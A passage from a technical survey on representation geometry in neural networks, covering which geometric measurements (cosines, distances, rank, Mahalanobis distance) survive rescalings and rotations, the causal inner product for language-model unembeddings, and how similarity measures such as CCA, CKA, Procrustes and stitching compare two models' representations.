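A direction can also be special because of its role in the model. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) takes the direction of the unembedding for the token the model is about to predict and calls it the prediction direction. This choice builds on the logit lens, which multiplies intermediate states by the unembeddings to see which tokens score highest. Guda removes the part of the residual stream along the prediction direction, then groups the remaining directions by how much the remainder varies along them between prompts.

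In 18 models, the prediction direction lay about 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation. This is not very surprising, because in 4,096 dimensions a random direction typically lies about 89 degrees from any one axis and about 87 degrees from a 12-dimensional subspace.

Guda also scrambled groups of directions while ten of the models wrote text. Scrambling the group with the most variation changed the first token for 64% of prompts. Scrambling the next group usually left several tokens unchanged, and scrambling a random group of 12 directions first changed the output after about 23 tokens on average. The experiment shows that directions with high variation matter to the output, but not that the predicted token gives them their importance, because removing a direction nearly perpendicular to them hardly changes which directions they are. In a forum post about the work, Guda acknowledges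 that the comparison still needs other tokens as anchors and that the random group is not a clean control.

We can't infer anything about single coordinates from this kind of privilege. If we rotate the residual stream and the unembeddings together, the prediction direction and the main axes of variation rotate too, and the angles between them don't change. The result would be the same in a model without outlier coordinates.

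The anchor has a different weakness, which is that the predictions don't fix its direction. Adding the same vector to every unembedding leaves all probabilities unchanged, as in the earlier softmax model. If the predicted token's unembedding is (0, 1), adding (3, 0) to all of them changes its direction by about 72 degrees. Weight penalties may limit such shifts in a trained model. The difference between two tokens' unembeddings would be a safer anchor, because the added vector cancels.

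### Comparing the axes with random directions

For a real layer, a researcher can first look for operations that act on each coordinate and check whether the surrounding weights can absorb them. The following test then shows whether training has singled out the axes:

1. Record the layer's activations for several thousand tokens. Keep the first token of each text separate, because its outliers are often the most extreme.
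2. Compute the kurtosis across the coordinates for each token, and average it over the tokens.
3. Apply a random rotation to all the activations and repeat the calculation. Do this for about 100 rotations.
4. Compare the original value with the range of rotated values.

Only the axes differ, so a value far outside the range must come from the axes. The rotated values are also a better baseline than the theoretical value of 3, which holds only for wide layers. With 10 coordinates, random directions give an average of about 2.5.

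If the original value is high, repeating the test after subtracting each coordinate's average over all tokens helps to interpret it. An outlier that disappears was nearly constant across tokens, so it cannot be used to distinguish inputs.

A kurtosis near 3 does not prove that the axes are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues note that features with Gaussian activations would also produce this value. Similarly, ICA cannot separate Gaussian factors.

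A claim about what a coordinate means also needs a comparison with random directions, but with a different statistic, such as classification accuracy. Suppose a researcher searches all 1,280 coordinates and finds that coordinate 17 distinguishes French from English sentences with 90% accuracy. The fair baseline is the best of 1,280 random directions, tested on the same sentences. If that direction also reaches 90%, the layer contains information about language, but the result gives no reason to attribute that information to coordinate 17 in particular.

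## Which geometric measurements keep their value

Researchers often describe representations by reporting that two vectors are close together or point in similar directions, or that a set of inputs fills only a few dimensions. These statements do not need a privileged basis, but most of them still depend on how the network happens to stretch its representation space.

### Fifteen measurements

The table shows which measurements keep their value under four of the families introduced earlier. D is a diagonal matrix that scales each coordinate, Q is a rotation, A is any invertible linear map, and φ is any invertible map that is continuous in both directions. Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations, and each column of the matrix H is one representation. The next layer's weights always change to match, so the outputs stay the same.

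| Measurement | D | Q | A | φ | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one coordinate | No | No | No | No | (Dh)ᵢ = dᵢhᵢ |
| Sparsity (number of zeros) | Yes | No | No | No | dᵢhᵢ = 0 exactly when hᵢ = 0 |
| Length | No | Yes | No | No | ‖Qh‖² = hᵀQᵀQh = ‖h‖² |
| Distance | No | Yes | No | No | ‖Qh − Qk‖ = ‖Q(h − k)‖ = ‖h − k‖ |
| Cosine | No | Yes | No | No | (Qh)·(Qk) = h·k, and lengths stay the same |
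| Nearest neighbours | No | Yes | No | No | Equal distances have the same order |
| Variance spectrum (eigenvalues of Σ) | No | Yes | No | No | QΣQᵀ has the same eigenvalues as Σ |
| Rank | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | rank(AH) = rank(H) |
| Linear separability | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | w·h = (A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah) |
| Parallel differences | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | h₂ − h₁ = c(h₄ − h₃) gives Ah₂ − Ah₁ = c(Ah₄ − Ah₃) |
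| Ratio along a line | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | h₂ = h₁ + t(h₃ − h₁) gives Ah₂ = Ah₁ + t(Ah₃ − Ah₁) |
| Embedding–unembedding product | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | (Af)·(A⁻ᵀd) = fᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀd = f·d |
| Mahalanobis distance (weighted by Σ⁻¹) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | (Av)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = vᵀΣ⁻¹v |
| Mutual information with a label y | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | I(h; y) ≥ I(φ(h); y) ≥ I(φ⁻¹(φ(h)); y) = I(h; y) |
| Topology (separate pieces, holes) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | φ⁻¹(φ(S)) = S, and both maps are continuous |

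Signed permutations preserve everything in the table, although they reorder single coordinates and change their signs.

Small examples show why some entries are marked "No". Tripling the first coordinate turns (1, 0) into (3, 0) and leaves (0, 2) in place. The first vector's length grows from 1 to 3, the distance between the two vectors grows from 2.2 to 3.6, and the origin's nearest neighbour is now the second vector. The variance of the first coordinate grows ninefold. Rotating (3, 4) to (5, 0) changes both its coordinates and its number of zeros. Scalings and rotations are linear maps, which are a special case of φ, so these "No" entries also apply to the columns on their right.

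For the remaining failures, let φ cube the first coordinate. The points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) become (0, 0), (1, 1) and (8, 2), which no longer lie on a line. The rank rises from 1 to 2, the middle point is no longer halfway between the others, and the steps from each point to the next are no longer parallel. A straight line can now separate the middle point from the outer two, which was impossible before. In Mahalanobis distance, the outer points were twice as far apart as neighbours, but now all three points are equally far apart, because this is true of any three points that form a triangle when distances are weighted by their own covariance. A readout would have to take the cube root of the first coordinate before applying its weights, so the logit is no longer the dot product of the new vector and a weight vector.

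Noise gives almost any set of real activations full rank, so researchers usually report an effective rank instead. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that every invertible linear map preserves exact rank but can change effective rank. A common measure of effective rank is the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares. Two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1 have a participation ratio of 1.02, but shrinking the first axis tenfold raises it to 2.

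Even φ leaves the true mutual information and topology unchanged, but many estimators of them use distances or bins, so a stretch can change the estimates too.

Yao and colleagues measure the strength of a claim by the widest family of transformations under which it still holds. This standard favours the lower rows of the table, but a measurement whose value is unchanged by too many transformations can no longer be used to tell different representations apart.

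### How far a cosine can move

The cosine of the angle between u and v is u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the table, two inputs pass through a network before and after we stretch one axis tenfold.

| Version | First input | Second input | Output weights | Outputs | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 3) | 2 and 5 | 0.71 |
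| Second axis stretched | (1, 0) | (1, 10) | (2, 0.3) | 2 and 5 | 0.10 |
| First axis stretched | (10, 0) | (10, 1) | (0.2, 3) | 2 and 5 | 0.995 |

A researcher could call the inputs nearly unrelated in the second network and nearly identical in the third, although both networks make the same predictions. Combining shears with stretches can give the cosine any value strictly between −1 and 1, because an invertible linear map can send two non-parallel vectors to any other non-parallel pair.

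Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted an invertible map after a hidden layer of trained image classifiers and its inverse before the next layer. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two images' hidden representations changed by 0.13 on average for a network trained on handwritten digits and by 0.05 for a small network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

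Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after. In both experiments the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct ones, was 0.72. For lists of ten, this means that about 8.4 neighbours stayed and 1.6 changed, not that about 28% changed, as Cain concludes. With a map that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, 37% of the photographs got a new closest neighbour. These figures show that the geometry can change this much without affecting the predictions, but because Cain chose the maps, they don't measure how much it differs between real training runs.

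The freedom to change geometry without changing the model's output is especially large inside attention heads. A head compares queries and keys only through their dot products, so in ordinary dot-product attention we can apply any invertible matrix to the queries if we apply its inverse transpose to the keys. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosines between them. If two keys are (1, 0) and (1, 1), stretching their second axis tenfold lowers their cosine from 0.71 to 0.10. Shrinking the second axis of the queries to match keeps every attention score the same, but KeyDiff might then discard different tokens. Rotary position encoding allows fewer such changes, but it still allows uneven stretches. Yao and colleagues dispute that the geometry of the keys explains why KeyDiff works, but not that it works.

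### Cosine similarity in recommender models

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found the same problem in a family of models simple enough to solve exactly. The data form a matrix X with a row for each user and a column for each item, such as a film. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where the rows of XA are the user embeddings and the rows of B are the item embeddings. Each prediction is the dot product of a user embedding and an item embedding, but practitioners often compare two items by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

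The first of two common training objectives is to minimise

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A and B appear only as the product ABᵀ, so replacing them with AD and BD⁻¹ changes nothing for any invertible diagonal matrix D. According to Steck and colleagues, this penalty has the same effect as randomly dropping inputs during training, and earlier experiments found that it predicted held-out data better than the second objective. The ambiguous objective is therefore one that people have good reason to use.

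To solve it, we write X = USVᵀ, where S is diagonal with singular values σᵢ and the columns of U and V are perpendicular vectors of length 1. If the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, the best product is

ABᵀ = V diag(1 / (1 + λ/σᵢ²)) Vᵀ.

Suppose there are two items, the singular values are 3 and 1/3, and the columns of V are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). With λ = 1, the diagonal factors are 0.9 and 0.1. The product ABᵀ has 0.5 on its diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere, but we can divide those diagonal factors between A and B however we like.

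| Where the factors go | First item | Second item | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All into A | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) | 0 |
| Half into each, as square roots | (0.67, 0.22) | (0.67, −0.22) | 0.80 |
| All into B | (0.64, 0.07) | (0.64, −0.07) | 0.98 |

The first row is an example of a result that Steck and colleagues call bizarre. Putting all the factors into A makes B equal to V, so every item is perpendicular to every other, however many items there are. The dot product between the two items also depends on the split. It is 0 in the first row and 0.40 in the other two. Only the product of a user and an item is the same for every split.

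The second objective penalises the two sets of embeddings separately:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²).

Doubling a column of B and halving the matching column of A now changes the penalty, so the solution is unique up to a rotation, and the cosines are unique too. The solution scales the i-th column of V by √(σᵢ − λ), or by 0 if λ exceeds σᵢ. For the two items above, the cosine is close to 0.80 when λ is tiny, 0.85 when λ is 0.1 and 0.98 when it is 0.3. Once λ reaches 1/3, the second direction disappears and the cosine is 1. The regulariser removes the ambiguity, but the measured similarity now depends on its strength. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

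They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five known clusters. With 50-dimensional embeddings, three reasonable rescalings of the same solution produced very different patterns of cosine similarity between items. They judged the patterns by eye, so the experiment shows that the cosines vary but doesn't measure how often this leads to wrong conclusions in practice.

Steck and colleagues suggest training the model on cosines, or comparing users by their rows of XABᵀ, which depend on A and B only through the product ABᵀ. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems because different layers have different regularisers, but prove their results only for linear models.

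### Normalising during training

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies directly, accepting the mathematics but attributing the problem to the training objective. If every item embedding must have length 1 throughout training, a stretch usually breaks this constraint by changing some of their lengths. Dividing by the length after training does not help, because the arbitrary stretch has already changed the directions. Bouhsine points out that CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and many other contrastive methods normalise embeddings to length 1 before computing the loss.

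The argument needs one more condition. Suppose every item lies at (±0.71, ±0.71). Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 moves the items to (±0.87, ±0.50). Their lengths are still 1, but the cosine between (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) rises from 0 to 0.50. Bouhsine's proof does not account for such cases. To rule out every rescaling of 768 coordinates, we need 768 items whose squared coordinates are linearly independent. Large collections normally vary enough to meet this condition, but a collection concentrated in a few directions may not.

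Bouhsine also notes that ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v) for vectors of length 1, so distance and cosine rank neighbours identically, but this doesn't show that either one measures similarity in meaning. Bouhsine proposes that a distance is meaningful if and only if the objective has no symmetry that changes it. The "only if" half is the invariance rule. The "if" half is too strong, because the second objective of Steck and colleagues is symmetric only under rotations, which preserve cosine, yet the cosine still depends on the penalty.

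### Weighting by an inverse covariance

A measurement can survive stretches if it adjusts for them. The Mahalanobis distance does this by measuring each direction relative to how much the representations vary along it. The cosine has a corresponding version:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u · vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

Suppose the two coordinates in the cosine example are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The weighted cosine is then 0.71, the same as the ordinary cosine. Stretching the second axis tenfold turns the vectors into (1, 0) and (1, 10) and raises the second variance to 100. The weighted product is 1 × 1 + 0 × 10/100 = 1, and the squared weighted lengths are 1 and 1 + 100/100 = 2. The weighted cosine is therefore still 1/√2 = 0.71.

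Whitening the representations and then taking ordinary cosines gives the same number. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) points out that whitening methods differ only by a rotation, so the choice of method doesn't affect inner products. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) use ICA to choose the axes, which lets them read the cosine as a sum of similarities, one for each interpretable axis.

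The weighted cosine depends on the inputs used to compute Σ. With inputs whose second coordinate had variance 100 in the original network, the weighted cosine of the same two vectors would be 0.995 instead of 0.71. It is therefore a property of the network together with a reference set, and a report should name the set.

Two common adjustments also break the invariance. The first is adding a small constant τ to the diagonal of Σ to stabilize its inverse. A step of length 1 along an axis with variance 0.01 has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 100, but adding τ = 0.01 reduces it to 50. If we stretch the axis tenfold, the squared distance is still 100 without τ but becomes about 99 with it. The second adjustment is using average products without first subtracting the mean. Adding the same vector to every unembedding leaves the predictions unchanged but alters these averages. *Concepts Whisper*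 (2026), which studies the geometry of concepts in transformers, uses both adjustments in its formula.

Weighting also determines some results in advance. If a researcher computes Σ from the same vectors they measure, the average squared length after whitening always equals the number of dimensions, as *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) notes. The spread of lengths also shrinks, from a theoretical 0.707 to 0.649 for 5,000 Gaussian points in 768 dimensions. The paper therefore compares embeddings with artificial data that have the same covariance and go through the same steps.

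There are practical reasons to whiten too. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) whitens to prevent a few dominant directions from producing high scores by themselves. *Concepts Whisper* found that concept directions lay away from the directions of highest variance in all 17 models it tested, and suggests that whitening helps sentence embeddings by amplifying the lower-variance directions. Whitening also amplifies noise in those directions.

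### The causal inner product

Invariance alone does not determine which geometry reflects meaning. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) try to choose such a geometry for a language model's unembeddings. They start from the fact that training determines the unembeddings only up to an invertible linear map and a shift, so it does not fix an inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles.

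Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently, and hold that such concepts should be perpendicular. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. A causal inner product is one that makes all causally separable pairs perpendicular.

Finding one directly would take thousands of concepts, so they assume that, for a word picked uniformly at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value for one concept does not help predict its value for a separable concept. For example, knowing that a word is French should not help us guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption applies to the vocabulary, not to ordinary text, where French passages might be mostly about men.

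Write the inner product as uᵀMv, and let the columns of G be a full set of separable concept directions, each of length 1 under M. Then:

1. Perpendicular directions of length 1 give GᵀMG = I, so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.
2. The columns of MG read off one concept each. By the assumption, these readings are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so (MG)ᵀ Cov(γ) (MG) is a diagonal matrix K, where γ is the unembedding of a random word.
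3. Combining the two gives Cov(γ) = GKGᵀ.
4. If K = I, then M = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

The result is the inverse-covariance weighting from above, with the vocabulary as the reference set. Park and colleagues choose K = I for convenience and say they have no principled reason to prefer it. That leaves 4,096 free numbers in LLaMA-2, whose unembeddings have 4,096 dimensions. The cosine table shows the effect of changing them. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are separable concepts, they stay perpendicular in all three versions, but the cosine between (1, 0) and the mixture (1, 1) ranges from 0.10 to 0.995.

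Park and colleagues tested the result on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, estimating each direction from pairs of words such as "accept" and "accepted". The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, but those for related concepts, such as the verb forms, were not. They also steered the model by adding Cov(γ)⁻¹ times a concept direction to its embedding of a text. Steering towards "female" changed the most likely next word after "Long live the" from "king" to "queen" and left the relative probability of "king" and "King" almost unchanged.

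The logits are linear in the embedding, so the weighted product of two concept directions equals the amount that steering along one changes the logits for the other. This holds whether or not the assumption about words is true. The steering experiment therefore measures the same product used to show that the directions are nearly perpendicular, so it is not independent evidence for that result.

### Objections to the causal inner product

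Near-perpendicular directions may be easy to get. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that whitening pushes word vectors apart and that random directions in high-dimensional spaces are usually nearly perpendicular anyway. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, which is 0.016 for LLaMA-2 and 0.022 for Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all its word vectors perpendicular, and invented categories would pass the same tests as real ones.

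Golechha and colleagues' experiments mainly address a follow-up by Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which uses the same whitening. It found perpendicular directions in hierarchies such as animals and mammals. Golechha and colleagues found the same pattern for categories made of random words, and with an untrained unembedding matrix. The directions for joy and sadness were also nearly perpendicular, though one might expect them to be opposite.

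The objection is strong against the zeros but does not account for the exceptions, such as the high product between English-to-French and French-to-German. Shared words could explain part of these. Let a, b and c be perpendicular vectors of equal length for an English word and its French and German translations. The differences b − a and c − b have a cosine of −0.5, whatever the words mean. Verb concepts have the same problem, since "accept" appears in more than one of the lists. Repeating the comparison with word lists that do not overlap would separate the effect of shared words from the effect of meaning.

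Distance from the centre may carry information that the shapes do not. A commenter on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language*, an earlier post on the same critique, reported repeating the test with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary. The random sets formed the same shapes as the animal categories but lay closer to the centre.

The method also handles only two-valued concepts whose words are single tokens, a limitation that *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) criticizes. For example, Park and colleagues could not use "princess" because LLaMA-2 splits the word into two tokens. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) nonetheless found the whitening useful, reporting that sparse autoencoders trained on unwhitened unembeddings did not learn meaningful features.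 This result supports whitening as preparation for training sparse autoencoders, but not the claim that perpendicular directions are separable concepts.

### The case for ordinary geometry

Training is likely to produce only a small part of the set of networks with the same outputs, partly because of weight decay. Weight decay works like the second objective of Steck and colleagues, in which a separate penalty on each factor of a product fixes how the factors share the scale. In a deep network, however, weight decay penalizes weights instead of representations, so it fixes the geometry less directly.

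Initialisation affects the final weights even without a penalty. Suppose a model predicts abx from x, where a and b are weights. Gradient descent in very small steps keeps a² − b² constant. If the best product is 6 and both weights start at 0.1, they both end at 2.45. If they start at 2 and 0.1, they end at about 2.88 and 2.08. The loss is the same in both cases, but a standard small random start makes nearly equal weights far more likely than very unequal ones.

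Bouhsine argues that objectives that normalise can narrow the family to rotations. Sharing weights can do the same. Some language models use one matrix for both the input embeddings and the unembeddings. If we ignore the gains of the final normalisation layer, a linear map R on the residual stream transforms the input embeddings by R and the unembeddings by R⁻ᵀ. The two can still share one matrix only if R = R⁻ᵀ, which makes R a rotation.

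Park and colleagues were surprised that ordinary cosines reflected meaning fairly well in LLaMA-2, where most separable concepts were already close to perpendicular. They suggest that initialisation or an implicit effect of training may keep the unembeddings about equally spread in all directions. Ordinary cosines did not reflect meaning in Gemma-2B, which uses the same matrix for embeddings and unembeddings. A geometry can therefore be nearly fixed without matching the concepts a researcher has in mind.

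Cosine similarity also has a good record in retrieval, where a system ranks documents by how closely their embeddings match a query. Steck and colleagues acknowledge many reports of success, and some cases in which the plain dot product worked better. Retrieval does not need an invariant cosine, because the system always uses the same coordinates and its developers can check the ranking against human judgements of relevance. If the ranking passes that check, they are justified in using the cosine to rank documents with that model, but not in treating a cosine of 0.3 as a fact about two meanings or comparing it with a cosine of 0.5 from another model.

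### Before reading an angle or a distance

A researcher who wants to interpret an angle or a distance should be able to show four things:

1. **Only harmless transformations remain at that layer.** For a distance, these are rotations and shifts. For a cosine, they are rotations and a single overall rescaling. Shifts are not harmless for cosines, because adding (10, 0) to both (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises their cosine from 0.71 to 0.996. For unembeddings, which are free up to a shift, this means measuring angles between differences.
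2. **If stretches remain, something else fixes the number.** It can be an inverse covariance, with a stated reference set. Otherwise the researcher has to retrain the model from several random starts and show that the result varies less than the difference that matters. Yao and colleagues ask for this evidence before anyone attributes a geometric property to more than a single training run.
3. **The value differs from what chance and the method produce.** Among the 351 pairs that 27 concepts form, random directions in 4,096 dimensions would give about one cosine beyond ±0.047. After whitening, the comparison should include an untrained matrix and categories of random words.
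4. **The geometry tracks what the claim is about.** A fixed angle between two word vectors could still reflect how common the words are. In LLaMA-2, the direction from common to rare words had large ordinary inner products with many unrelated concepts. A claim about meaning therefore needs evidence from outside the geometry, such as human similarity ratings for words of equal frequency.

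## How to compare the representations of two models

To test a claim about retraining, researchers usually compare how two networks represent the same inputs. The networks' coordinates rarely correspond, so comparing the vectors entry by entry would make even equivalent networks look unrelated. Similarity measures avoid this by ignoring some differences. A similarity score is informative only if the differences it ignores are the ones that training does not determine.

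### Four measures and a small case

Let X be a matrix whose n rows are one network's representations of n inputs, and let Y be the same for the other network, with the inputs in the same order. We subtract each matrix's average row from all of its rows, so adding the same vector to all of a network's representations doesn't affect the comparison.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) takes the linear combination of X's columns and the linear combination of Y's columns that correlate most, then repeats this with combinations uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The mean of these correlations is

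‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖_* / p,

where the columns of Q_X are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the columns of X, Q_Y does the same for Y, ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values, and p is the smaller of the two widths. An invertible linear map does not change what the columns span, so CCA ignores it. A variant called SVCCA first drops the directions with the least variance, keeping enough to explain a fixed share such as 99%. It still ignores rotations, but a stretch can change which directions it keeps.

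Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. This equals the cosine between two tables of dot products, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which list how similar each pair of inputs is in each network. Rotations and an overall rescaling leave it unchanged.

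Procrustes alignment finds the rotation Q that minimizes ‖X − YQ‖. If YᵀX has the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, the best rotation is UVᵀ. If we scale each matrix so that its squared entries sum to 1, the remaining squared distance is 2 − 2‖YᵀX‖_*.

Stitching tests whether one network can use the other's representation. It connects the early layers of a network f to the later layers of a network g through a simple trained layer h:

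F(x) = g_late(h(f_early(x))).

If F performs well, f's representation contains what g's later layers need, in a form that h can translate. The test does not detect differences that h can undo or that g's later layers do not use.

Suppose we have four pictures, A to D, each showing a white square. From A to D, the square's position is 1, 1, −1, −1, its brightness is 1, −1, 1, −1, and whether the picture has a border is coded as 1, −1, −1, 1. The reference network represents each picture as (3 × position, brightness) and outputs the brightness. The table compares it with four other networks. SVCCA keeps 90% of the variance, which here is one direction. The last column gives the share of the output's variance that remains after linear stitching into the reference network.

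| Other network | Mean CCA | SVCCA | CKA | Procrustes (squared) | Stitching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference, rotated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| (position, 3 × brightness) | 1 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 100% |
| (3 × position, border) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0% |
| (3 × border, brightness) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 100% |

The CKA in the second row follows from the dot products between pictures. In the reference network, the dot products of A with A, B, C and D are 10, 8, −8 and −10. In the other network, they are 10, −8, 8 and −10. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 72. The same calculation with two copies of either list gives 328. The other pictures give the same totals, so CKA is 72/328 = 0.22.

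The last two rows have the same CCA because each network shares one of its two directions with the reference. CKA is high if the shared direction has a lot of variance and low if it has little. Stitching ranks the two networks in the opposite order to CKA, because the output depends on the low-variance direction. Geometry and function can disagree in similar ways in real networks. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which networks remained functionally compatible although their representations were misaligned.

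Stitching results also depend on how much h can compute by itself. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Lenc and Vedaldi used an affine layer (a linear map with a shift) to join image classifiers trained on different data sets, and that the combined model performed well. Success with a deep, flexible h would be much weaker evidence, because h could learn part of the task.

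### Which measure fits which theorem

| What the theory fixes | Suitable measure | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| A diverse last layer, up to an invertible linear map | CCA | Many more inputs than coordinates |
| Only the visible part of a last layer | Linear stitching into the other model's unembeddings | Test on new inputs |
| A layer up to a rotation, as in smallest-weight linear networks | CKA or Procrustes | Real evidence that stretches are excluded |

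Nielsen and colleagues prove a lower bound on mean CCA that approaches 1 as the models' logits approach each other, which connects the first row to imperfectly matched models. Procrustes has an advantage in the third row because the distance that remains after alignment is an average version of the error ε in the definition of near-identifiability, while CKA has no such interpretation. For a middle layer that no theorem covers, any of these measures can describe how similar two networks are, but a low score does not refute a theoretical prediction.

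### When a measure ignores too much

CCA is useless for comparing layers that have at least as many neurons as there are inputs. Kornblith and colleagues prove this for every measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps. Suppose X and Y each have n linearly independent rows, one per input, and p ≥ n columns, one per neuron. We can add p − n rows to each matrix to make it square and invertible. If X⁺ and Y⁺ are the completed matrices, then A = (X⁺)⁻¹Y⁺ is an invertible map with XA = Y. A measure that is unchanged by A must give X and Y the same score against any third representation, whatever the two networks learned.

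Subtracting the mean makes the problem appear with one fewer coordinate. In the four-picture example, any network with three coordinates that vary independently would have a mean CCA of 1 with the reference, even if its coordinates were random numbers.

Scores are inflated even below that width. For two unrelated random representations, the mean squared correlation is about p/(n − 1), where p is now the larger of the two widths and n is the number of inputs. With 768 coordinates and 1,000 inputs, this is 0.77. Getting it below 0.05 takes more than 15,000 inputs.

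Kornblith and colleagues tested similarity measures on ten convolutional image classifiers that differed only in their random initialization. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer of another network, according to each measure, was the corresponding one. CKA found the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time and linear regression 45.4%. The best versions of SVCCA and CCA found it 15.1% and 10.6% of the time, close to chance. On transformers, whose layers all had the same width, every measure did better than chance. These results are therefore strong evidence against using CCA on very wide layers, but weaker evidence against using it when there are many inputs.

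Their other argument is that a stretch changes what a network learns even if later weights could undo it, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Networks trained from different random initializations also tended to agree on their high-variance directions. This is a good reason to measure stretches when the claim is about what training tends to produce, but it does not make them identifiable from the predictions.

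Mutual information ignores even more differences, because any invertible map preserves it. All five networks in the example give the four pictures four different vectors, so each pair of networks shares 2 bits of information, the most that four equally common pictures allow. At the other extreme, an entry-by-entry comparison would treat the reference and its rotated copy as different. CCA and CKA fall between these extremes, and reporting both helps to show how two networks differ. If there are enough inputs, a high CCA with a low CKA suggests that the networks differ mainly by a stretch.

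### How CKA misleads, and the baselines it needs

Two models can have a high CKA and still disagree in most directions. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) expresses CKA as a version of CCA that weights each direction by its variance. This weighting is why the network in the third row of the table scored 0.99 without representing brightness. Kornblith and colleagues found that two trained classifiers shared only about 10 dimensions of a 64-dimensional layer, roughly one for each class.

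CKA also rises when inputs are few and layers are wide. For two independent Gaussian representations of width d, measured on n inputs, it is close to d/(n + d), or 0.8 for 4,096 coordinates and 1,024 inputs. Murphy and Zylberberg (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, found that shuffling which brain recording belonged to which stimulus hardly changed the ordinary CKA score, so the score carried little information about responses to the stimuli. They recommend a debiased version, which corrects the numerator and denominator of CKA separately. This removes much of the bias but does not make the ratio unbiased. According to Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, CKA has no exactly unbiased estimator, but a related distance does. Recording only some of the neurons causes further errors, which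 *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) describes as predictable distortions of both CKA and SVCCA.

Searching for the best-matching layers adds another bias. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 layer pairs, and the highest of 900 chance scores will usually be well above the average. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both biases by repeatedly shuffling the inputs of one model, in the same order at every layer, and rerunning the whole search. If s is the best score without shuffling and τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ. For example, a raw CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25. If some inputs belong together, such as frames from one video, the shuffle has to respect the grouping.

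Shuffling only tests whether the representations are related at all. Two untrained networks can pass this test because both transform the same pictures, so testing a claim about learning also requires untrained networks as a baseline. Kornblith and colleagues included this baseline and found much lower similarity than between trained networks.

CCA, Procrustes and stitching fit a map to the data, so they also need to be tested on held-out inputs. A rotation of 512 coordinates has 130,816 free parameters. If it is fitted to a few hundred inputs, it can align unrelated representations well on those inputs, but the alignment will fail on new ones.

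### A rotation between separately trained transformers

If training favours no direction of the residual stream, separately trained transformers should differ by something like a random rotation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, May 2026) reports this for a small two-layer transformer and for nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random starts. It is a single-author preprint, and its largest model has only about 70 million parameters.

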